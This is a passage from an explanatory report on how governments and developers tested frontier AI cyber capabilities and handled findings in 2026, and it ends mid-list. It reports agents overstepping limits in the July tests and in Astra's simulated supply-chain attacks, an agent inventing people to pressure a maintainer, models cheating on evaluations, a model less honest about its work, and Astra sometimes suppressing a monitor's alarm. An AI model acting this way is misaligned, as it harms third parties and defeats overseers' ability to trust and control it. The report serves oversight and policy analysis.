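Government tests in chemistry have produced fewer public numbers. CAISI worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. These scores measure knowledge and willingness to answer, but they don't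 measure how much the models increase a user's capabilities.

### When a test is too short or the version changes

The time limit can also greatly affect the results. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. If the institute had stopped every run after a day, it would have missed at least half of the successes and might have reported that the model solved the network only occasionally.

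A limit on tokens can have the same effect. The British institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on a separate set of short cyber tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones. The limit for The Last Ones was 100 million. Under the lower limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt. The institute says its low limit understates what models can do, which is acceptable for tracking a trend but could mislead someone deciding whether to release a model.

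Testers also need enough time to test safeguards. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes several generations of models earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The developers had made real progress, but the testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, and a team that had stopped after an hour would have missed some of those weaknesses.

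Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 the institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers who only check whether the model reached the goal may count a cheat as a success. To catch cheating, they have to read the record of what the model did, which takes much longer.

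Testers can also receive a different version of a model from the one customers get. OpenAI said of Zero Energy that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the company launched the model with stricter safeguards. Customers therefore may not be able to simply repeat the attack. This doesn't weaken the finding about capability, because the institute had switched the safeguards off on purpose. It would be more serious if the released version were more capable than the tested one. With Mythos Preview, the institute raised its estimate after receiving a later checkpoint of the same model.

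### The 122 runs of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Staff found that an agent in a routine cyber test had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. They stopped the test and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then the agents had been acting on real people and organisations, on and off, for three days.

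The test compared an old simulated network with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models 122 times in total. As was common practice, it gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

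Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), but these percentages are not reliable as rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a login credential that another company's agent had left behind, according to OpenAI (2026). Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort, so a repeat of the test could give very different numbers.

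The institute thinks the agents went out of bounds mainly because they kept looking for new ways to finish a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. The institute had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

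The institute said its evidence was mixed on whether the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real. An agent may behave differently when it believes everything around it is part of an exercise than when it knows otherwise.

Most of this account comes from the institute's investigation of itself. The institute published a technical report. GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of the actions broke GitHub's rules. OpenAI's description of its model's two actions matches the institute's, but OpenAI learned of them from the institute on August 3, six days after the discovery. The institute said it would arrange an independent review by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models.

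A private testing company, Irregular, had a similar accident that month. It told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. The invented name of a practice target matched that of a real website, and a model broke into that website. A rule against using the internet would not have prevented this, because the model had no indication that it was online.

OpenAI responded by reviewing its terms for outside tests. It wants clearer agreement on what a model may attack, when testers may give the model internet access or lower its safeguards, how they monitor the test, when they must stop it, and how quickly they report an accident. After July, testers and developers also had to agree on what the model could do to anyone outside the test, whereas their main concern had perhaps been what testers could do to the model.

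### Testing GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

The July incident gave the British institute an idea for a new test. In September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the institute gave the model a security task. This time the institute also simulated the outside world, so the model could attack software beyond the scope of the task without harming anyone.

Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. The institute had again switched off the cyber classifiers. When it then rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

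Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The result may therefore depend partly on how the testers wrote that reply, and a plain "no" might have stopped some of the attacks.

The institute's main worry was that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, which could bias the result in either direction. A model may act more recklessly than usual if nothing real appears to be at stake, or more carefully if the situation looks like a safety test.

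OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. It wrote in its system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

Both findings can be true. An ordinary coding task rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, so a model can improve on average and still do worse in the rare situations where an attack would help. The institute built its test around such a situation. For a company that wants help with its code, OpenAI's figure is probably the better guide. For someone planning to run Astra on hacking tasks with the filters off, as testers do, the institute's figure is more relevant. OpenAI also tested its own product on internal tasks, so outsiders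 cannot easily repeat the test.

### Safer ways to run dangerous tests

After the July incident, the British institute decided to require staff to justify internet access for each test. It also began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and added checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The setup error in that test still gave the models a better starting position than planned, but this time they could not reach anyone outside.

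These precautions may lead testers to underestimate the danger, because an agent that can't download tools may perform worse than a real attacker would. Testers can reduce this problem by putting likely tools inside the simulation in advance, but they have to guess which ones a model will try to use.

In the United States, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on October 16 for organisations that train and test powerful agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to restrict agents to an approved list of network connections, define in advance what each agent may do, and have a policy for shutting agents down. The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a test starts or resumes, and they recommend attacking the controls to check whether they work. The practices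 draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Because the practices are voluntary, a developer in a hurry to launch may be tempted to skip the slower ones.

### A finding that led to a fix

This testing is meant to find problems that the developer can still fix. In September 2025 the British institute said it and CAISI were working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported that month that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product launched in July that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

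The case shows why access after launch is useful too, since CAISI was attacking the finished product with its protections on. The flaws were also easy to repair because they were in the software around the model, which engineers can change in hours. If testers find that a model itself is too good at hacking, the developer may have to retrain it, add new filters or limit who can use it, any of which can take weeks.

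A weakness fixed in one model can return in the next. OpenAI says it retried the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra to make sure they no longer worked. A government tester can do the same with its own past findings if it kept a precise record of them and the developer gives it access to the new version.

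## Passing a finding between government and developer

OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, which suggests that CAISI had told OpenAI's engineers exactly where the flaws were. If an official had only phoned OpenAI's chief executive to say the product was unsafe, the engineers would have had to find the flaws again themselves. How the government reports a finding affects how soon the developer can act on it and whether anyone can check it afterwards.

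### Five ways to report a finding

The table lists the main routes, from the least to the most formal. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Route | Who can use it | Speed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call between senior people | Officials and executives who can get each other on the phone | Minutes | Each side's own notes, if any |
| Standing technical contact | Government testers and developers with an agreement | Hours to days | Emails and shared files |
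| Written report | Anyone, though an unknown author may wait for a reader | Days to weeks | A document that both sides can reread and test |
| Bug-bounty submission | Outside researchers who accept the developer's rules | Minutes to submit, longer for an answer | A dated entry with the replies |
| Federal clearinghouse | Anyone with a software flaw to report | Possibly weeks or months | A formal case |

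A phone call suits a warning that can't wait, such as an attack in progress, but details can get lost. If an official tells an executive that a model "can write exploits" (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), engineers who hear this from the executive can't tell whether the official saw a few lines of code demonstrating a known flaw or a finished attack tool. A month later, the official and the executive may remember the call differently and have no record to check.

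Testers and engineers who already work together can settle such a question in an afternoon. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the June suspension ended, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators during tests. It also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so they can test them. It said it would do this quickly, but it set no deadline and did not define "significant". Even a close relationship doesn't guarantee speed. UK AISI had worked with OpenAI for years, but OpenAI learned of its model's part in the July incident six days after the institute discovered it.

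A written report takes longer to prepare, but an engineer can follow it step by step and a second agency can use it to repeat the test. A report can also reach new readers. The US government acted against Fable 5 after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers.

In a bug-bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to report flaws, usually for a reward. Anthropic opened one for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. The programme takes only cyber jailbreaks, so a researcher who gets Fable 5 to explain how to culture a pathogen would have to report it another way. A government tester could use the programme, but not if the prompt contains classified information. The government won't see other people's reports unless Anthropic shares them.

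### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", where companies and agencies can pool reports of software flaws. AI models have made such flaws much easier to find, so a volunteer who maintains a popular program may get the same report from ten teams and have no time left to fix the flaw. The order requires the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real and help decide which to fix first.

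Latham & Watkins calculated that the deadline was July 2 in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model* (2026). The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14. Officials would not name the companies taking part, Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026).

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* summarises CISA's August explanation of how a report moves through the system. Gold Eagle's software first screens the report and removes duplicates. If the report qualifies, the software opens a case in VINCE, a platform where the person who found the flaw, the software's maker and government coordinators can work on it together. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon University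 hosted VINCE until September 17, when CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, on its own systems.

Gold Eagle is running, but there is little evidence of what it has achieved. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the programme had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. The government does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has handled or the repairs it has sped up. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, urged officials to record a baseline at the start because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

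She and other experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the clearinghouse could handle the volume of reports. Moussouris said that the Carnegie Mellon team behind VINCE had too few analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. The move to VINCE-NT probably shifts more of this work to CISA, which has staffing problems of its own. Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. He saw more value in the government telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. That seems right because the government, unlike a volunteer programmer, knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

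Industry has set up at least three similar projects. One is Chainguard's, so Lorenc has a competing interest. He predicted that every vulnerability would have "some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

Participation is voluntary. Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that this would put banks and national security at risk, and said he had seen a stronger draft of the order. Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The signed order also shortened the government's access to new models, so the deadline was not the only change.

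A voluntary clearinghouse needs companies to trust it with flaws they haven't yet fixed. As of July 29, the administration had not explained how companies could join or what confidentiality rules applied, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Latham & Watkins had already pointed out that the order does not protect submissions from freedom-of-information requests or from use in enforcement.

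Banks have a particular reason to worry about Gold Eagle, which exists to share findings across government, because the Treasury had promised to keep the results of their security scans private and away from regulators. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, told American Banker that the biggest risk was sharing flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data" (*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it, as the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

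Hackers would also want a collection of unrepaired flaws. Moussouris asked why they would attack a thousand software projects one by one if a single database held everyone's flaws.

Gold Eagle is of little use for reporting a jailbreak. Section 2(d) covers only software vulnerabilities, and CISA describes VINCE-NT as a tool for flaws that may receive an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A prompt that gets a chatbot to help a hacker is unlikely to qualify. If the jailbroken chatbot finds a flaw in a web browser, the clearinghouse can take a report of the browser flaw, but the jailbreak still has to be reported to the chatbot's developer or to CAISI. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse but did not say that it would report jailbreaks there.

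### What a usable report contains

A developer can't do much with a government tester's report that says only, "Your model helped us attack a water company." A more useful report might say that on October 5 the testers entered one prompt 20 times in the public app, and that in 14 cases the model found a flaw in a water company's software and explained how to exploit it.

The report should give the date and the exact version of the model, because developers change models and filters without changing the product's name. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who overlooks the notice could attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5.

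The testers also need to state which safeguards were on, so that the developer doesn't waste time looking for a flaw in filters that were off during the test.

Full transcripts let the developer see how much of the work the model did. The model may have searched through thousands of files for the flaw, or the tester may have pointed to the faulty line and asked what was wrong with it. But a transcript of a successful jailbreak also shows how to repeat it, so the parties have to limit who sees the transcript. If the prompt is classified, the agency could look for an unclassified one that produces the same behaviour.

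The developer can use the number of attempts and successes to decide how many times to try reproducing a finding before disputing it. Suppose its engineers enter the prompt five times and get five refusals. If the true success rate were 70%, as the testers' 14 successes in 20 attempts suggest, a set of five attempts would produce only refusals about once in 400 times, so something has probably changed since the test. If the testers had reported one success in 400 attempts, the engineers should expect five refusals.

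To support a claim that a new model is more capable, the testers should give weaker models the same prompt, tools and number of attempts. If an older model finds the flaw in 13 of 20 attempts, the new one has added little. The testers should also state what harm they claim the model makes possible and what an attacker would still have to do. A finding that the model lets a beginner shut off a town's water is much more urgent than a finding that it saves an expert a day's work.

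### Coordinated disclosure for software and for AI

Software security already has a procedure, called coordinated disclosure, for handling this kind of dangerous information. The person who finds a serious flaw privately tells the developers who can fix it, and everyone who knows about it agrees to an embargo, which means keeping it secret until an agreed day. The developers write a patch, and companies that distribute the software get advance notice so they can prepare. On the agreed day, the patch and the details of the flaw are released together.

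Participants mark their messages with Traffic Light Protocol labels, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. Red restricts a message to its named recipients, amber lets an organisation share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, green allows sharing within a trusted community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. The labels have no legal force, so they work only if everyone cooperates.

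In August 2026, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, that could let an attacker take over a web server. They worked on a patch with PHP's maintainers, OpenAI and WordPress, and planned to release it on October 21 or 22 (accounts differ). It is unclear whether Gold Eagle played any part in this work. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's security staff, who traced one attempt to exploit the flaws to October 17, before the planned release.

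The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaw in the ten hours before the announcement on October 21, and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. PHP released the patch that day. On October 26, CISA gave federal agencies three days to install it, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

Although the embargo failed, website owners could still protect themselves from those two flaws by installing the patch, whereas a jailbreak may have no such fix. Anthropic responded to the June report by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who sends 1,000 such requests might therefore get a few through, although Anthropic says the resulting answers are not detailed enough to help. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often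 than before. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

It is hard to say when a jailbreak embargo should end. If a researcher publishes once the developer blocks 99% of attempts, readers can start looking for variations that get through. If she waits for a complete fix, she may never publish, and other researchers can't learn from her work or check whether the developer's fix works. A reasonable compromise might be a fixed embargo, after which the researcher publishes a general description but keeps the exact prompts private.

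Developers of closed models have one advantage over PHP's maintainers. When Anthropic updates a classifier on its own servers, its customers get the new version without installing anything, whereas each website's owner had to install the PHP patch. CISA told owners whose versions were too old for the patch to take their systems offline. Developers of open-weight models are in a worse position than PHP's maintainers, since a user who has downloaded a model can decline an update.

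A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and telling only one developer leaves the others exposed. Telling all of them makes a leak more likely, and someone has to decide who hears first. Software companies have argued over this too. According to Hackaday, when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, a few companies got early notice and advertised that they were already safe, while the makers of Linux systems were unprepared.

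The procedure fits dangerous capabilities least well, because what needs repair may be outside the model. If testers discover that a new model can break into hospital software, its developer can restrict the model, but the software remains vulnerable. The testers also need to warn the software's makers, preferably before the model is released. Gold noted that some AI companies have held back models to give important partners time to repair their systems. In biology, there is often nobody who could issue a patch. A finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen would have to go to the developer and the few officials who can judge it, and might never be safe to publish.

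### Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks

The developer and the government both have to judge how serious a reported finding is. Anthropic wrote in June that the industry had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, so developers didn't know which findings to fix first and governments had no standard for when to act. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

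Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts work much faster, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
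| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Reviewers score capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise they add up the four scores and convert the total into a level, which they may then raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, one that is more dangerous in combination with other open findings, and a single output that is alarming on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

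This last reason makes up for a weakness in adding the scores. A secret jailbreak that works once, after a week of effort, would score low on three axes, but few people would call it minor if it revealed a way into most of the world's web servers.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with hypothetical cases involving Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used open-source logging software. In two cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021, the month the flaw became public, and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can. These cases get more severe ratings than a third, in which someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain in the third case is zero and the level falls to CJS-0.

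The example also clarifies that the rule against lowering a level stops assessors from calculating a level and then arguing for a lower one. They can still reach a lower level by scoring the jailbreak again when better tools are available, or by giving it low scores in the first place.

Measuring a finding against existing tools is sensible, because a developer that treated every rediscovery of Log4Shell as an emergency would have less time for new threats. But much depends on which tools the assessors choose. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw in 18 of 20 attempts, while an older model finds it in 2 of 20. An assessor will see hardly any gain if they ask only whether the older model can find the flaw, but a large one if they ask how much sooner an attacker would succeed. The answer also depends on the attacker, because a foreign intelligence service may already have tools that a criminal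 gang lacks.

The baseline rises as companies release better models. If three developers release models that can all find the same serious flaws, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the other two offer and may get a low score. Attackers could still be much better equipped than they were a year earlier. The scale measures only what a particular jailbreak adds, so officials would need to track the overall danger to the public separately.

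Anthropic has a stake in the choice of baseline. In June it defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could do the same things as the jailbroken one. In the draft, that comparison is the first test and can end the assessment. Anthropic's stake doesn't make the test wrong, and the test would give a high score to a jailbreak that unlocked something new. But a developer that scores its own product can choose the comparison models and write their prompts. A government tester should at least be able to rerun the comparison.

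Anthropic uses a similar baseline to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. If Anthropic overestimates what those other models can find, the classifiers may let a dangerous request through, and the result may then rate as harmless on Anthropic's scale.

A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score once it is public. This gives everyone a reason to keep quiet, but a leak could suddenly raise the level without any change to the model. The developer also can't know whether someone less trustworthy has found the same technique.

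Most of what is known about other organisations' views of the scale comes from Anthropic. The company says it is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos models for defensive work. Amazon's involvement is useful because its researchers reported the bypass in June and may be less inclined to play down such findings. Anthropic also says the government gave feedback, but does not describe it. It does not claim that any company or agency has agreed to use the scale, so an official who receives a jailbreak report marked CJS-1 is free to treat it as an emergency.

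## Deciding whether to release, restrict or delay

After a review, the developer usually decides whether to release, restrict or delay the model. The government can force the decision only in some cases.

| Outcome | Who decides | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full release with the usual safeguards | Developer | GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra |
| Release with stronger safeguards | Developer | GPT-6 Astra |
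| Release to trusted partners only | Developer, together with the government under Executive Order 14409 | Claude Mythos Preview, before the order existed |
| Delay or cancellation | Developer | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Withdrawal after release | Developer, or the Commerce Department through export controls | Claude Fable 5 |

A developer can also combine these. OpenAI delayed Astra, strengthened its safeguards, and then kept its strongest cyber functions for vetted users.

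### The weight of a government finding

Suppose CAISI tells a developer on Monday that a model due out on Friday can help a beginner attack a power company. The developer can postpone the release, spend the week building a filter, or conclude that CAISI is wrong and release the model anyway. The developer doesn't have to explain its choice to anyone. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so customers might never hear about the warning.

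The developer still has reasons to heed the warning. It may be correct, and a company that ignored it would be in a very bad position after an attack. The developer must also guess whether ignoring one office of the Commerce Department will bring an order from another. UK AISI is not backed by such powers, but it publishes, so a developer that rejects its advice may have to defend the decision in public.

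A government tester's finding may also matter under the developer's own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. If a finding indicates that a model has reached a higher level, OpenAI judges whether it has and, if so, should add safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for launch after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The leadership and the group both relied on an internal report that OpenAI has published only in summary.

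### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that only members of Project Glasswing would get Mythos Preview. No government body had yet published findings about the model, and UK AISI did so six days later. The institute may have told Anthropic something privately before the announcement, but there is no public sign that its tests influenced the decision. American testers may also have seen the model, but they don't appear to have published any results.

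The British findings gave outsiders a reason to take Anthropic's fears seriously. They didn't settle whether the restriction was necessary, since the institute had shown only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well, averaging 71.4% on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, Digital Watch reported. Despite the similar results, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with safeguards, while Anthropic had confined Mythos Preview to partners, and neither company broke any rule.

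### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began to slow the release of Astra on August 7, when it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the Critical level, and the company began the release two days later.

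A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's experts tested this by giving Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and no hints. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts later realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

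Irregular also used Astra to find severe flaws, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's rating therefore treats the model as more dangerous than Irregular's results alone would suggest. OpenAI's willingness to give its own model a high rating is reassuring, but outsiders cannot repeat the browser test because OpenAI is withholding the product's name while its makers fix it.

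The restriction affects some tasks much more than others. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit. With Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to find out which flaws are really dangerous, but criminals could use them too. Even Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend Daybreak Blue afterwards.

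Before Astra's release, UK AISI had seen the model attack outside software without permission in the institute's simulation. OpenAI summarised this in its system card of September 3, so it knew about the problem when it released the model. The institute published its own post on September 28, according to its list of publications, so customers had to rely on OpenAI's summary for more than three weeks. The summary was fairly frank and included the fake identities Astra had invented to deceive software developers, as well as the test's main limitations.

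It is hard to tell whether the finding changed the release. OpenAI added a system that monitors for unauthorised actions and can pause or end a task. This would be a sensible response to what the institute saw, but OpenAI says it developed the system as a result of using Astra internally.

The monitoring also has weaknesses. It relies partly on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI found this reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a system and hide it, the model sometimes kept the monitor from raising the most urgent alarm. A specialised monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. The production monitoring also doesn't cover Astra in one of OpenAI's older interfaces for programmers, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same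 time.

The US government also reviewed Astra, but neither side appears to have published the American testers' findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers asked for changes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to replace.

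Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to cut corners when a task became difficult. But it sometimes carried on without asking for permission. The two traits may be connected, because a model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task is more likely to try one its user has not allowed. UK AISI gave a similar explanation for the accidents in its July tests.

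No government body is known to have tested GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI made this decision, which the company attributes to its internal tests. The British institute published its post on the older Astra on September 28, the day the news broke, and was also worried about a model exceeding its scope. OpenAI had known the institute's results since early September at the latest. They may have led its staff to test scope more carefully, but the company hasn't said so.

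OpenAI was also under pressure from outside. It was investigating a series of security incidents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Cancelling was probably also cheaper than it would have been for Astra, because OpenAI already had a similar model on sale.

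A company has more reason to play down a model's faults when it goes ahead with a launch than to exaggerate them when it gives one up. Even so, OpenAI does not appear to have published the failure rates or the threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. Outsiders know that GPT-6 Astra passed and GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but not by how much.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Under section 3(b)(iii) of Executive Order 14409, a developer that joins the voluntary procedure chooses its early partners together with the government, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing before the order existed. In section 2(c), according to the Federal Register, the president also told the Department of Homeland Security to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including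 covered models where appropriate.

Early access lets defenders search their own systems for vulnerabilities before attackers can use the same model. The government and the developer have good reason to choose these defenders together. The government may know that foreign hackers are probing a certain pipeline company, while the developer has a better idea of which organisations can use the model well.

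If partners get a model only two weeks before the public, they may find many flaws that nobody can repair in time. The patch for the two PHP flaws came out about two months after researchers found them. A rural hospital with one computer technician can do little with a list of 200 flaws in software it bought. Giving early access to the makers of widely used software would probably protect more people, because one repair reaches all their customers.

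Many of those makers are large companies, which adds to the worry about favouritism. Early access is commercially valuable. If two security firms compete for a bank's business, the one with the new model can offer to find flaws that the other would miss. Nolan reported in August that the list of partners was secret, and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start in AI.

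The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no appeal for those left out. An official could favour companies that support the president, and a rejected company would struggle to prove it. Developers also have reason to favour their biggest customers and investors. Each side could object to the other's bad choices, but they could also trade favours. The order requires officials and developers to "collaborate" without settling who decides if they disagree.

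Publishing the list would show hackers whose accounts to steal, which is a good reason to keep it private. OpenAI plans for the theft of trusted users' accounts, and individual members must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. But the risk of account theft is a weak reason to hide the criteria, which the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish. Hospitals could then see how to qualify, and hackers would learn very little.

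The order also doesn't mention foreign partners. American infrastructure depends on foreign products, so excluding the companies that make them could leave Americans exposed. If a German company makes the controllers in an American water plant, the plant's owner may use the new model to find a flaw but still need the German company to repair it. Allies may also object if their banks have to wait for access while American competitors fix their systems.

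However, each additional partner gives rival states another place where they could steal access, and export controls may require a licence for foreign staff. OpenAI said it was restricting Astra's access programme for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions", but did not name them. A reasonable compromise would be to admit foreign companies whose products American infrastructure relies on, under the same security conditions as American partners.

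### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

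The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409 in some ways. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while the accord also covers biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems on their own. The accord also applies during training, well before the 30 days of government access.

Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set dates. CNA (2026) reports, from a White House statement, that the companies agreed to the following:

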